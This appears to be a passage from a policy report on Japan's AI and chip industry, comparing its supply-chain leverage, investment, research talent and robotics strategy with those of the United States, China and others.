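China's problem is nearly the opposite of Japan's. It has designers such as Huawei, many domestic customers and an experienced chipmaker in SMIC, but it cannot buy the best machines. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC makes advanced chips with older machines that use 193-nanometer light. It prints the finest layers in several passes because a single pass would blur the pattern. Each extra pass adds time, cost and another chance of misalignment, which lowers yields.

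SMIC has made 7-nanometer chips for Huawei in volume since 2023, and has since made somewhat finer ones. No Japanese company can yet make such chips in volume. Chinese engineers had a prototype EUV machine by 2025, though it had not produced working chips by the end of that year. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is also trying to produce the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei is short of. China is well ahead of Japan in making AI chips without foreign help, but Japan is better placed to obtain good AI chips as long as Nvidia and TSMC keep selling to it.

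### Testing Japan's bargaining power

Japan's materials and machines could in theory give it some protection against losing access to those chips. A supplier's bargaining power depends on how long its customers could manage without it, and on whether refusing to sell would hurt them more than it would hurt the supplier.

Photoresist is probably Japan's strongest product by the first measure. It spoils within about six months to a year, so a factory cannot stockpile years of supply, and a replacement needs long testing because small changes can ruin a wafer. Ajinomoto's film is in a similar position. Machines give Japan less immediate leverage because a factory that already has Tokyo Electron's equipment can keep using it, although it will need spare parts and cannot easily expand. Foreign companies have almost half of the wafer market and would expand if Japan stopped selling.

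Japan tried something like this in 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime labor. It tightened controls on exports to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers) and a plastic for displays. The Japanese government described this as a security measure. South Korean chip factories kept running because Japan still approved many exports and companies found other ways to get the materials.

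South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020, as Samsung and SK Hynix turned to domestic and other suppliers. Replacing the most advanced photoresist took longer, but by 2022 a Korean company had developed one that Samsung could use. Japan lifted its export controls in 2023 after relations improved. By then, Japanese suppliers had permanently lost some sales, and South Korea had not given Japan what it wanted in the labor dispute.

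Withholding supplies from the United States would make even less sense. Nvidia could not finish its chips without Ajinomoto's film, but Japan would then go without those chips too. Japanese chip factories also need machines and software from American companies, and Japan relies on the United States for its defense. The likelier benefit is that American officials, knowing how much of their own supply comes from Japan, have a reason to leave chip sales to Japan unrestricted and to consult its government before changing export rules.

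Japan has mostly used its position alongside its allies. In 2023 it restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in coordination with American and Dutch controls aimed at China. The restrictions slowed Chinese chipmakers but also encouraged them to buy Chinese machines for less demanding steps. China accounted for more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales at times in 2024, so ending all sales there would take away money the company needs for research.

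China can also retaliate further up the supply chain, because Japan depends on it for some of the inputs to the products that give Japan leverage. China separates about 90% of the world's rare earths and refines nearly all of the world's gallium. AI chips contain little of either, but chipmaking machines use rare earth magnets, and yttrium, another rare earth product, protects the inside of etching machines from the gases they use. Japanese companies also buy much of the raw material for high-purity hydrogen fluoride from China.

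In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held back rare earth shipments to Japan, and Japan responded by investing in an Australian producer and building up stocks. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. In January 2026, after Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan, China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses if they were for Japan's military or for uses that would strengthen it. It also opened a trade investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking.

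Japan has diversified its supply of the heavier rare earths much less, and new mines and refineries usually take many years to build. Until they open, any Japanese government that considers stopping exports of photoresist or machines to China has to expect a shortage of these rare earths in Japan.

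## Investment by companies and the state

Investors put $1.1 billion into Japanese AI companies in 2025, $12.4 billion into Chinese ones and $285.9 billion into American ones, according to Stanford HAI. Japan's government now spends a good deal on AI and chips to try to make up for weak private investment. But the country's biggest AI investor, SoftBank Group, invests mostly in the United States.

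Figures for "AI investment" can refer to at least four things. Private investment is what venture capital funds and other investors pay for shares in AI companies. Capital spending is what companies pay for data centers and the chips in them. Government spending is money in approved budgets. Announced plans are sums that a government or company hopes to see spent, often over many years.

Adding private investment, capital spending and announced plans together would count some money more than once. When SoftBank buys new shares in OpenAI, OpenAI can use the cash to rent computers from Oracle, which buys chips to provide them. The same dollars then appear as both private investment and capital spending, and may already have appeared in a plan announced a year earlier.

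### Private investment in AI companies

The first four columns below come from Stanford HAI. The last column is total investment since 2013 divided by the number of companies that first received funding in those years.

| Country | Investment, 2025 | Newly funded companies, 2025 | Investment, 2013–2025 | Average per company, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 1,953 | $757.3 billion | $85 million |
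| China | $12.4 billion | 161 | $131.8 billion | $75 million |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 172 | $34.1 billion | $32 million |
| France | $4.4 billion | 84 | $15.6 billion | $28 million |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 79 | $19.6 billion | $35 million |
| Germany | $3.9 billion | 92 | $17.2 billion | $35 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | 59 | $10.8 billion | $33 million |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | 56 | $7.0 billion | $16 million |

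Japan ranked 14th in AI investment in 2025, behind Belgium and Singapore. It does better on the number of companies funded. Since 2013, more AI companies have received funding in Japan than in South Korea, but the Japanese companies received half as much on average.

Japanese venture funds are small, partly because pension funds and insurers put little into them. Japanese startups in all industries raised only about ¥780 billion (roughly $5 billion) in 2024. The Tokyo stock exchange has also long accepted very small companies, so many startups went public early and then stopped growing. Sakana AI, one of Japan's best-funded AI startups, raised about $135 million in November 2025. That is twice the average for an AI funding round worldwide, but 28 rounds that year exceeded $1 billion, including one in which OpenAI raised $40 billion. Without OpenAI's round, American AI funding that year would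 still total about $246 billion.

The Stanford figures cover venture capital, private equity and similar deals for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. They leave out what established companies spend on their own AI work, including the models that NTT, NEC and Fujitsu fund from their own budgets. Google and Meta spend far more this way, so including such spending would probably widen Japan's gap with the United States.

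State money is the biggest omission from China's total. Government guidance funds, which invest public money both for profit and to serve industrial policy, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. The funds probably invested most of this late in the period, but even three times that average would bring China's 2025 total to only about $35 billion, an eighth of the American figure. China is clearly ahead of Japan with or without this money.

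The Japanese government admits in its draft AI Basic Plan of mid-2026 that the country's gap in private investment with growing countries widened up to 2025, even though Japanese companies were investing more. The Stanford data support this, showing that American private investment rose by 160% in 2025 and Chinese investment by 32%. The American increase of about $176 billion was 25 times the total invested in Japanese AI companies since 2013.

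### Capital spending on data centers

Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, *Fortune* reported in October. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and the companies spend part of the money abroad, including in Japan.

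Nobody publishes a comparable total for Japan, but the data centers in development there allow a rough comparison. They have about 2.1 gigawatts of planned capacity. Recent American sites have 3.1 kilowatts of capacity and cost $84,000 per Blackwell chip. At those rates, the Japanese data centers would hold about 680,000 chips and cost about $57 billion if they were all filled with AI chips. The four American companies spend that much in a month. Most of the Japanese sites will take years to build, and foreign companies own several of the largest.

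Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Alibaba, one of the largest cloud companies in China, promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages $18 billion a year, a twelfth of Amazon's 2026 plan, though American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.

American cloud companies could pay for much of their expansion from the profits of existing businesses, such as advertising and online software. No Japanese company has profits on this scale. Toyota, usually the most profitable, earned about ¥4.8 trillion (roughly $30 billion) in the year to March 2025, a seventh of what Amazon plans to invest in 2026. Toyota also has to spend money on developing its cars and factories.

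### Japan's public money

In November 2024 the government of Shigeru Ishiba, Takaichi's predecessor, announced a plan to support AI and semiconductors with at least ¥10 trillion ($63 billion) by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion was for grants and research contracts. The rest was for share purchases, loans and guarantees, some of which the state could get back. The government hoped this would lead to ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years.

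The framework exists mainly to reassure companies. Building a chip factory takes longer than one budget period, and investors want to know that support will continue. But the ¥10 trillion is a political promise until parliament approves it in a budget.

For fiscal 2026, METI got about ¥1.23 trillion ($7.9 billion) for AI and chips, according to the business news site Verdict. This was nearly four times the ¥332.8 billion in METI's initial budget for fiscal 2025.

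The increase is smaller than it looks. Earlier governments paid for most of this support through supplementary budgets, which parliament passes during the year. The fiscal 2023 supplementary budget alone contained roughly ¥2 trillion for chips, and METI's list of programs under the framework also includes money from the fiscal 2024 one. Takaichi's government has moved more of the support into the regular budget, which makes it easier for companies to predict but does not necessarily mean more money. The fiscal 2026 supplementary budget contributed little or nothing. Parliament passed it in June to soften the effect of higher energy prices, according to Japan Herald's *Japan parliament enacts 3.11 trln yen extra budget for FY 2026*.

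One of the main programs received ¥673.8 billion for fiscal 2026. Officially, it supports telecom networks more advanced than today's 5G, but METI also uses it to fund AI foundation models and chipmaking research. The ministry puts the money into a fund at NEDO, a state agency for industrial technology, which hires companies, universities and research institutes to do the work. METI aims for at least half of the resulting technologies to reach practical use.

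Most of the fiscal 2026 money probably goes to two projects. Noetra's first-year grant of about ¥387 billion and the ¥630 billion for research at Rapidus make up about 83% of the ¥1.23 trillion budget, if both come from it. Concentrating the money makes sense for a chip factory, which is useless if half finished, but is harder to justify for AI models, where nobody knows which approach will work. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that later payments to Noetra depend on progress, which gives the government some control over the money.

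METI has requested ¥7.8 trillion for fiscal 2027, which The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) converts to $49 billion. Only about ¥1.4 trillion ($8.8 billion) of this is specified for AI, chips and robots, according to Reuters. The ministry also listed AI among several items without giving amounts. The ¥1.4 trillion falls under a new "strong and prosperous Japan" investment category, which has no upper limit on requests. The lack of a limit partly explains the record total, and the finance ministry may approve much less.

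Japan's public spending compares well with that of the United States. According to Stanford HAI, the American government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Japan's $7.9 billion for a single year includes chips, whereas the American figure excludes tens of billions of dollars in chip subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS Act. Still, given the relative size of the two economies, a lack of public money is not the main reason Japan is behind.

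#### Tax incentives

Tax breaks do not appear in these budgets, but the Cabinet Office names two in the draft Basic Plan as ways to attract private investment. The first, for productive equipment, lets a company either deduct the full cost from its taxable profits in the first year or take a tax credit of 7% of the cost (4% for buildings). For an AI cluster costing ¥100 billion, the credit is worth up to ¥7 billion. The deduction mostly lets the company pay its tax later.

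To qualify, a large company must invest at least ¥3.5 billion and expect an annual return of at least 15%. A data center with customers already signed up might meet the return requirement, but a company training an experimental model would find it hard to promise that much.

The other incentive lets companies subtract 40% of certain research costs from their tax, up to a limit, in a few strategic fields, including AI and chips. Both incentives are worth most to companies that make large profits. A startup that is losing money owes little corporate tax, so it gains little from either, and Japan's private investment is weakest in startups.

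### The targets for 2040

The government's draft Basic Plan assumes large public and private investment up to fiscal 2040. Vertical AI is AI built for one industry or field, using that field's data. The averages below assume an exchange rate of ¥159 to the dollar and a period of 14 years, which is the period The Star gives for the wider investment program.

| Field | Total to fiscal 2040 | Average per year | Average per year in dollars |
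|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical AI | ¥23.1 trillion | ¥1.65 trillion | $10.4 billion |
| Physical AI, mainly robots | ¥10.5 trillion | ¥0.75 trillion | $4.7 billion |
| Semiconductors | ¥68.0 trillion | ¥4.86 trillion | $30.5 billion |
| Total | ¥101.6 trillion | ¥7.26 trillion | $45.6 billion |

The total is about $640 billion, less than the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. At that rate, they would spend about $15 billion, the yearly average for vertical and physical AI combined, in roughly a week.

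The ¥101.6 trillion for AI and chips is the core of Takaichi's growth strategy, according to Yu (2026) in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*. The full ¥370 trillion plan also covers many other industries. To make room for the plan, the cabinet relaxed long-standing limits on public spending in July, according to Levi Li (2026) in *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*.

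Very little of the ¥101.6 trillion is committed. The draft plan lists the figures in a footnote as assumptions. The ¥1.23 trillion for fiscal 2026 is about 1% of the total and may not count toward it if the 14 years start in fiscal 2027. The ¥1.4 trillion that METI has requested for fiscal 2027 would cover about a fifth of the average annual amount. Even the whole ¥10 trillion framework, part of which the government has already spent, is about a tenth of the total. Companies and future governments would have to supply the rest.

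In February 2026, a working group on AI and semiconductors was discussing an investment roadmap. Japan's Cabinet Office and METI justified the roadmap partly by citing growing competition from the industrial policies of the United States, China and the European Union, in *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026). On 6 November, the government chose 28 priority products and technologies, including AI and semiconductors, from a list of 62. It intends to complete an implementation plan by the end of the year, with the next five years as a period of intensive investment, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Picks 28 Priority Items for 370-T.-Yen Investments* (2026).

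The semiconductor target is the most plausible, because companies know how to spend that much on factories. Rapidus says it alone needs more than ¥7 trillion for its first two chip generations, and foreign companies' factories in Japan would presumably count too. The target for vertical AI requires a bigger change, because its yearly average is more than nine times what investors put into all Japanese AI companies in 2025. Most of the money would have to come from hospitals, manufacturers, banks and the government paying for AI in their own operations.

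They might do so if it pays. The same footnote cites an official estimate that faster adoption of AI would raise the yearly growth of total factor productivity (output that more labor or capital does not explain) by 0.2 percentage points. Over 14 years, the economy would become about 2.8% larger than otherwise:

$$1.002^{14} \approx 1.028$$

With GDP at roughly ¥650 trillion, that is worth about ¥18 trillion a year by the end of the period, which would be a good return on ¥33.6 trillion of investment in vertical and physical AI. But the estimate covers the use of AI from any country, and a Japanese factory that ran an American model could become just as productive. The estimate is therefore a better argument for adopting AI than for developing it at home.

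### Why Japanese money goes abroad

Japan has plenty of savings to invest. In slides from November 2025, METI argued that Japan's productivity growth compares well with that of other rich countries and that its economy has grown slowly mainly because companies have invested too little at home. Since the financial crisis, many companies have invested more abroad but not in Japan. From 1995 to 2022, Japan's stock of capital grew by about 19% (0.66% a year), and the American stock by about 67% (1.92% a year).

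Companies had good reasons to invest abroad. Japan's population is shrinking, so a new factory or shop at home usually has fewer future customers than one in the United States or Southeast Asia. Companies had further reasons in AI, where the leading developers are American, few Japanese startups could put a billion dollars to use, and a large data center near Tokyo may wait years for electricity.

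SoftBank Group invested $30 billion in OpenAI in 2025, 27 times what all private investors put into AI companies in Japan that year, and held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of the year. In February 2026 it promised another $30 billion, which would raise its total investment to about $65 billion and its stake to about 13%. The Stanford figures count investment in the country of the company that receives it, so about a tenth of the United States' private AI investment in 2025 seems to have come from SoftBank.

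The investment has done well on paper so far. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in its March 2025 funding round and at $730 billion, before new money was added, in its February 2026 round. No Japanese AI company has offered a comparable return or could have absorbed so large an investment.

SoftBank is also building American infrastructure. In January 2025 it joined OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX in launching Stargate, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centers across the United States by 2029. In 2026 it launched SB Neo, an American venture to rent out computing power. It has bought the American chip designer Ampere for $6.5 billion, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion. To help pay for its AI investments, SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares in October 2025 and has borrowed heavily.

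The Japanese state is also sending money to the United States. In the 2025 tariff agreement, it promised up to $550 billion of investment, loans and guarantees for projects there. One of the first projects, announced in February 2026, is a 9.2-gigawatt gas power station in Ohio. A SoftBank company is to run it, and it should mainly serve data centers. The promise is nearly as large as the 14-year target for AI and chips in Japan, though the government made it to get lower tariffs and much of it will be loans and guarantees.

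### The digital trade deficit

Japan also paid about ¥6.7 trillion more for foreign digital services in 2024 than it earned from selling its own abroad. This digital trade deficit was roughly three times that of a decade earlier and close to the ¥7.26 trillion a year assumed for AI and chips in the 2040 targets. Economists usually calculate the deficit from three parts of the balance of payments: computer services such as cloud computing, license fees for software and media, and a business category that includes online advertising and consulting.

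A METI official warned in February 2025 that growing use of foreign cloud and AI services could increase the deficit further, according to JIPDEC's *令和7年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2025). This seems likely, because if office workers start paying for AI agents as they now pay for email and spreadsheets, most of the money will go to American companies unless domestic products improve a lot.

Still, the deficit is a poor measure of dependence on foreign AI. Much of it comes from spending on advertising, video streaming and consulting. A company that builds on a free Chinese open-weight model depends on a foreign developer but hardly adds to the deficit. A rising deficit can be a good sign if companies are paying for tools that make them more productive.

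Japan can easily afford its digital deficit for now. In 2024 it earned about ¥40 trillion more from its investments abroad than foreigners earned from their investments in Japan, six times the digital deficit. But this income mostly goes to the owners of Japan's foreign assets, many of whom reinvest it abroad, while hospitals, shops and local governments pay the cloud bills.

### Whether foreign ownership adds to Japan's capability

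SoftBank's investments would help Japan most if they brought technology or favorable access, and there is some evidence that they do. SoftBank and OpenAI have a joint venture that sells AI systems to Japanese companies, and SoftBank's engineers can learn from building very large American sites before they build similar ones in Japan. But customers elsewhere can also buy OpenAI's products. SoftBank itself said in 2025 that it would spend $3 billion a year on them across its companies, and some of that spending adds to Japan's digital deficit.

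SoftBank's stake of 11% or 13% does not give it control of OpenAI, so it can't order the company to hand over its weights or keep serving Japan if the US government forbids it. SoftBank's data centers in Ohio and Texas are also subject to American law, so they do little to protect Japan against being cut off.

Pressing companies to keep their money in Japan would achieve little until the country has more electricity for data centers and more AI companies worth funding. The $30 billion that SoftBank put into OpenAI in 2025 would have bought about 357,000 Blackwell chips at $84,000 each, 13 times as many as Noetra plans to install. But the chips would have needed about 1.1 gigawatts of electricity, more than any single site in Japan could have provided, and Japan had no developer ready to use them. Had SoftBank not invested in OpenAI, most of the money would probably have gone to some other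 foreign investment.

SoftBank Group's profits could eventually pay for the large data centers it wants to build in Japan, but its losses could harm Noetra sooner, because the group is the biggest shareholder of the telecom arm that leads Noetra. If OpenAI's value fell sharply, the group would have to repay its debts with less valuable assets, and might cut back in Japan just when Noetra needed money for its Sakai cluster.

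## Researchers and engineers

Japan ranks from third to fifteenth in the world for AI talent, depending on the measure. It ranks highest on patents and lowest on number of specialists, and South Korea and Singapore have overtaken it at the main research conferences. More funding would take years to change this, because most Japanese researchers need about nine years at university to earn a doctorate.

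Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI. The number of university researchers is an estimate the Mitsubishi Research Institute (2026) made for the Cabinet Office. The conference figures come from the education ministry's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), as reported by the science news site 客观日本 (2024).

| Measure | Japan | United States | China | Japan's rank |
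|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers in AI and advanced robotics, 2023 | 4,300 | 14,000 | 100,000 | 5th of 7 |
| Papers at the AAAI conference, by first author, 2020 | 37 | 434 | 680 | joint 7th |
| AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 5th |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 6.9% | 51.9% | 29.8% | 3rd |
| Top AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 6,280 | 220,520 | not covered | 15th of 21 |
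| Net migration of these specialists, 2025 | 0 | +26 | not covered | joint 9th of 21 |

### Research papers

AI researchers present much of their best work at annual conferences because journals are too slow for the field. NISTEP counted papers at four of the largest (AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS and ICML) by the country of the authors' institutions, so a Japanese researcher at Google in California counts toward the United States. In 2015 South Korea and Singapore were level with Japan or behind it, but by 2024 both were ahead, and at some conferences India was too. Japan's output grew, especially at NeurIPS and ICML, but more slowly than theirs.

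Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had American authors and 41 had Chinese authors. Japan is not among the ten places Stanford HAI lists, the lowest of which had four papers. Chance matters a good deal in a sample this small, but Japan was also missing from the list in the previous three years.

Japan has the same problem across the natural sciences. It ranks third in research spending and fifth in the number of papers, but 13th in papers among the world's most-cited 10%, according to Nippon.com's *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers*. It published 3,163 such papers a year in 2022–24, 15% fewer than in 2020–22. They made up 4.8% of its total, compared with a world average of 10%. According to JST's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025), Japan has kept its rank partly because the number also fell in many other countries as China's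 share grew.

The education ministry already wants Japan to rank third by fiscal 2035 in the number of AI-related papers among the most-cited 10% (MEXT, 2026). Unlike the third-place goal in the November outline, this one has an indicator and a deadline.

### Patents and headcounts

Japan is strongest in patents. It received about 5,300 AI patents in 2024, or 4% of the world total and 4.3 per 100,000 people. South Korea received more, at 14.3 per 100,000 people, despite having less than half of Japan's population. Japan ranks third in patent citations, but the ranking covers patents granted since 2010, so it partly reflects older work. The ranking also favors countries with many patents, because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

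The two headcounts are less reliable than they look. The Mitsubishi Research Institute did not count researchers directly. It took the number of AI papers and multiplied it by the number of researchers per paper in related fields:

$$\text{AI researchers} = \text{AI papers} \times \frac{\text{researchers in the field}}{\text{papers in the field}}$$

For Japan the ratio was 0.60 researchers per paper, which implies about 7,200 papers. Japan published more AI papers than Britain, yet the institute estimates that Britain has 8,600 researchers, twice as many as Japan. Most of that difference comes from the ratio, which the institute calculated from narrower fields for Japan than for other countries. The estimates also exclude company researchers, who develop nearly all frontier models.

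The count of top authors and inventors comes from the data company Zeki, which identifies people by public work such as papers, datasets and models. It finds about five per 100,000 people in Japan and 65 in the United States. A thirteenfold gap is hard to believe, and Zeki's figure for South Korea, about 12 per 100,000, also looks low. Zeki probably misses many people who publish in Korean or Japanese or whose employers keep their work private. The data may be better for comparing groups within a country. Women make up only 17.5% of the Japanese specialists, the lowest share of the 21 countries compared.

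Zeki's figures show no net migration of these specialists into or out of Japan in 2025, which probably means that few people move in either direction. The United States still had a net inflow, but it had fallen from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 (both 12-month averages). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Japan therefore has an unusual chance to recruit people who would once have gone to California, though the figures do not yet show it doing so.

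### Pay

Pay is one reason Japan may struggle to compete for engineers. Software developers in the United States earned a median of about $133,000 in 2024, while systems engineers in Japan earned an average of roughly ¥5.7 million, or $36,000 at ¥159 to the dollar. Even after adjusting for Japan's lower prices, the American developers earn about twice as much.

The pay gap is far wider for top researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million, and DeepSeek advertised research jobs at up to about 1.5 million yuan ($210,000) a year. Some Japanese companies have made exceptions to their normal pay scales. Since 2019, for example, NEC has been willing to pay outstanding new researchers over ¥10 million ($63,000). That is high for Japan but less than half what an ordinary American developer earns.

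### The projected shortage for 2040

METI expects Japan in 2040 to be short of 3.39 million people who can use AI and robots. The figure covers mechanical engineers, IT engineers and similar occupations, though newspapers often describe the missing workers as AI specialists. Only about 330,000 of them would need a graduate degree in science or engineering.

The ministry built the projection with the research institute RIETI, whose model estimates the effects of AI and robots separately for each industry and occupation, as Fukao (深尾) (2025), in *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計*, explains. It works in four steps:

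1. METI assumes that domestic investment grows by 4% a year to ¥200 trillion in fiscal 2040, and that the economy grows by 1.7% a year after inflation.
2. It estimates how many workers each industry would then need, and divides them into occupations using past trends and the share of each job that machines could do.
3. It projects the supply of workers from population and employment forecasts, and divides them up mainly by past trends.
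4. It subtracts supply from need, which gives 4.43 million workers for 7.82 million jobs. Japan had 2.36 million such workers in 2022.

METI's *「2040年に向けたシナリオ」の定量化と2040年の就業構造推計について* (2025) projects that the economy would grow by only 0.1% a year without an active industrial policy. Japan would presumably need far fewer engineers in that case, so the projected shortage depends largely on the assumption that the government's growth plans succeed. The method also leaves out pay. If employers raised salaries to compete for engineers, more people would train as engineers and companies would find ways to manage with fewer.

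The first version of the projection, in May 2025, had 1.72 million workers for 4.98 million jobs, a shortage of 3.26 million, according to Xinhua's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025). Eight months later METI had raised projected demand by 57% and projected supply by 158%. The shortage changed little because the two increases almost canceled out, so the estimate is less stable than the shortage figures alone make it look. The ministry still marked the new figures as provisional.

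### Why Japan fell behind

The evidence is strongest for a shortage of doctoral students. The number of people starting a doctorate in Japan peaked in fiscal 2003. 客観日本 (2024) reported that it recovered by 4.4% to about 15,000 in fiscal 2023, but that most leading researchers surveyed by NISTEP still called the supply of capable candidates severely inadequate. In the early 2020s, Japan awarded roughly 125 doctorates a year per million people, compared with more than 280 in the United States and more than 300 in South Korea.

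Cost explains part of this. Koiwai (小岩井) (2026) writes that universities in France, Germany and the Netherlands charge doctoral students no tuition, and that leading American science departments usually pay their students' tuition. Japan's national universities normally charge about ¥536,000 a year. The Engineering Academy of Japan has asked the government to abolish the fee and pay living costs. Japanese companies have also traditionally hired engineers after a master's degree and paid little extra for a doctorate.

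Seniority pay and language are weaker explanations. Seniority pay makes it hard for a company to reward a brilliant 28-year-old, and poor English makes it harder to follow new research or hire foreigners. Both may hold Japan back compared with the United States. But South Korea also has a tradition of seniority pay and a language just as distant from English, so they don't explain why it overtook Japan after 2015, though the number of doctorates might.

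Reliance on IT contractors makes it harder for Japanese companies to improve their own systems with AI, though it has little to do with how many papers Japan publishes. About three quarters of Japan's IT engineers work for IT companies, many of them integrators that build systems for other businesses. In the United States only about a third do, and the rest work directly for banks, retailers and other businesses that use IT. METI projects the same imbalance in 2040, with a surplus of 1.02 million workers in the IT industry and a shortage of 1.25 million of the same kind of worker in manufacturing.

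Japan's shortage of frontier teams where engineers can learn is probably important too, though hard to measure. NISTEP's study of the 2020 AAAI conference found few Japanese papers written jointly by universities and companies, so what one group learns may not reach the other. This shortage is as much a result of Japan's weakness in AI as a cause of it.

### Recruitment and training

The government has put more than ¥100 billion into J-RISE and similar programs to attract foreign researchers and raise salaries, according to *Japan's Plan* by AcademicJobs. The money is for all the sciences, and AI is one priority. In the draft AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office promises better pay and living conditions for top AI researchers from Japan and abroad, but gives no amounts.

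Visas are not the main obstacle to recruiting foreigners. Japan awards points for education, experience and salary, and someone with 80 points can apply for permanent residence after one year. Since 2023, researchers and engineers with a master's degree or ten years' experience can skip the points if they earn at least ¥20 million a year, but few Japanese employers pay that much. Another visa lets recent graduates of top-ranked foreign universities stay for up to two years while they look for work.

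Support for doctoral students has improved, and the BOOST program has paid selected students in AI fields since 2024. But in 2025 the education ministry decided that from fiscal 2027 its largest doctoral program, SPRING, would make living-cost payments only to Japanese citizens. About 40% of SPRING recipients in fiscal 2024 were foreigners, most of them Chinese. The change will leave more money for Japanese students, but it makes little sense for a country trying to attract researchers from abroad.

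The draft plan divides AI workers into five types:

- proper users, who know enough to use AI safely and should eventually include everyone
- researchers and developers
- implementers, who understand both AI and a particular workplace and can fit one to the other
- governance specialists, who write and run the rules for safe AI
- innovators, who use AI to change businesses and society

The government treats implementers as the core group, which fits its emphasis on AI for particular industries. It plans contests and retraining for them but sets no target for how many there should be. METI also wants to regroup the advanced national IT exams into three fields, one of them data and AI, from fiscal 2027.

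Researchers could easily lose out under this approach. The education ministry (MEXT) argues in a June 2026 discussion draft, *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について*, that strategic autonomy requires Japan to be able to understand AI and lead research on it, as well as use it.

### Foreign laboratories in Tokyo

OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024. Microsoft Research opened a laboratory there that November, and Anthropic opened an office in October 2025. Google has employed AI researchers in the city for much longer.

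Critics worry that such offices will hire the few people whom NTT, Preferred Networks and the universities most need to keep. Foreign companies can offer higher pay, more computing power and a chance to work on better models. Others argue that these offices train people who later start or join Japanese companies. Sakana AI is the best example, since two of its founders had worked for Google in Tokyo.

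The effect of foreign AI companies' Tokyo offices on Japan's supply of researchers probably depends on what the offices do. OpenAI and Anthropic came to Tokyo mainly to sell to Japanese companies and support them, and a sales office doesn't train many researchers or draw many away from other employers, while a research laboratory does both. A laboratory is likely to help Japan on balance if its staff would otherwise work in California, because people who stay in Tokyo can still change employers or teach. If they would otherwise have joined a Japanese developer, Japan loses their work for some years. Migration figures can't show which effect is larger, because they omit people who change employers without leaving the country.

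### AI that does specialists' work

AI that writes code could fill much of the projected shortage. Chibagin Computer Service, an IT company in the Chiba Bank group, used AI to cut the work of moving an old system to newer software from 12.5 person-months to 2.0, according to an ITmedia item relayed by AIニュース (2026). If AI sped up half of all engineers' work by that much and left the other half unchanged, each engineer would get 1.72 times as much done:

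$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{2.0}{12.5}} \approx 1.72$$

The 4.43 million workers METI expects in 2040 could then do the work of 7.6 million, close to the 7.82 million it says Japan will need. This estimate is optimistic, because rewriting old code suits AI unusually well and METI's figures already allow for some automation. Companies would also order more software if it became cheaper. METI says faster progress in AI could increase demand for these engineers, while cutting the need for office workers in 2040 from 10.4 million to 6.7 million.

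Integrators have less reason to welcome the change. Many charge by the person-month, so a company that finishes a job in 2.0 months instead of 12.5 loses 84% of its revenue from that job unless it changes its pricing. Fujitsu's president, Takahito Tokita, has said this model has reached its limits. Workers may resist less than elsewhere. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* suggests that fewer people may lose their jobs to AI in Japan than in other countries, because of long-term employment and labor shortages.

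Because its workforce is shrinking, Japan has more to gain than most countries from AI that does routine engineering, and it can buy that AI from abroad. It could also gain from AI in sciences where it has good laboratories. The education ministry wants an AI-driven laboratory system within three years that could develop new materials ten times faster.

When AI does more of the research on AI itself, a developer's progress depends less on how many researchers it has and more on its computing power and the quality of its own models. The Mitsubishi Research Institute estimates that Japan has nearly a third as many university AI researchers as the United States, but Japan probably has no more than about a twentieth as much computing power for AI. American developers can also use their newest models for research before selling access to anyone else. Automated research would make Japan's shortage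 of AI researchers matter less, but would probably widen the American lead in frontier models.

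## Robots, self-driving vehicles and the use of AI at work

Japanese companies are among the world's strongest makers of factory robots, but American and Chinese companies are well ahead in AI-driven robots and driverless taxis. People in Japan also use AI less than Americans do, although the size of the gap varies between surveys. The government still expects Japan to win in this area.

### The government's reasoning

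In the draft AI Basic Plan, the government bets on vertical AI (for single industries) and physical AI (in robots and vehicles). Its argument has three steps:

1. Workplaces introduce vertical AI first. As they use it, they turn their experience into data, including tacit knowledge (what skilled workers know but have never written down).
2. Developers use the data to train physical AI, and robots and vehicles act on its decisions.
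3. Labor shortages supply the customers, so Japan can adopt such machines early and improve them in use.

The Japanese government says in its robot strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), that the advantage is moving from those with the most computing power and web text to those who can combine models, machines and safety systems and keep improving them on site.

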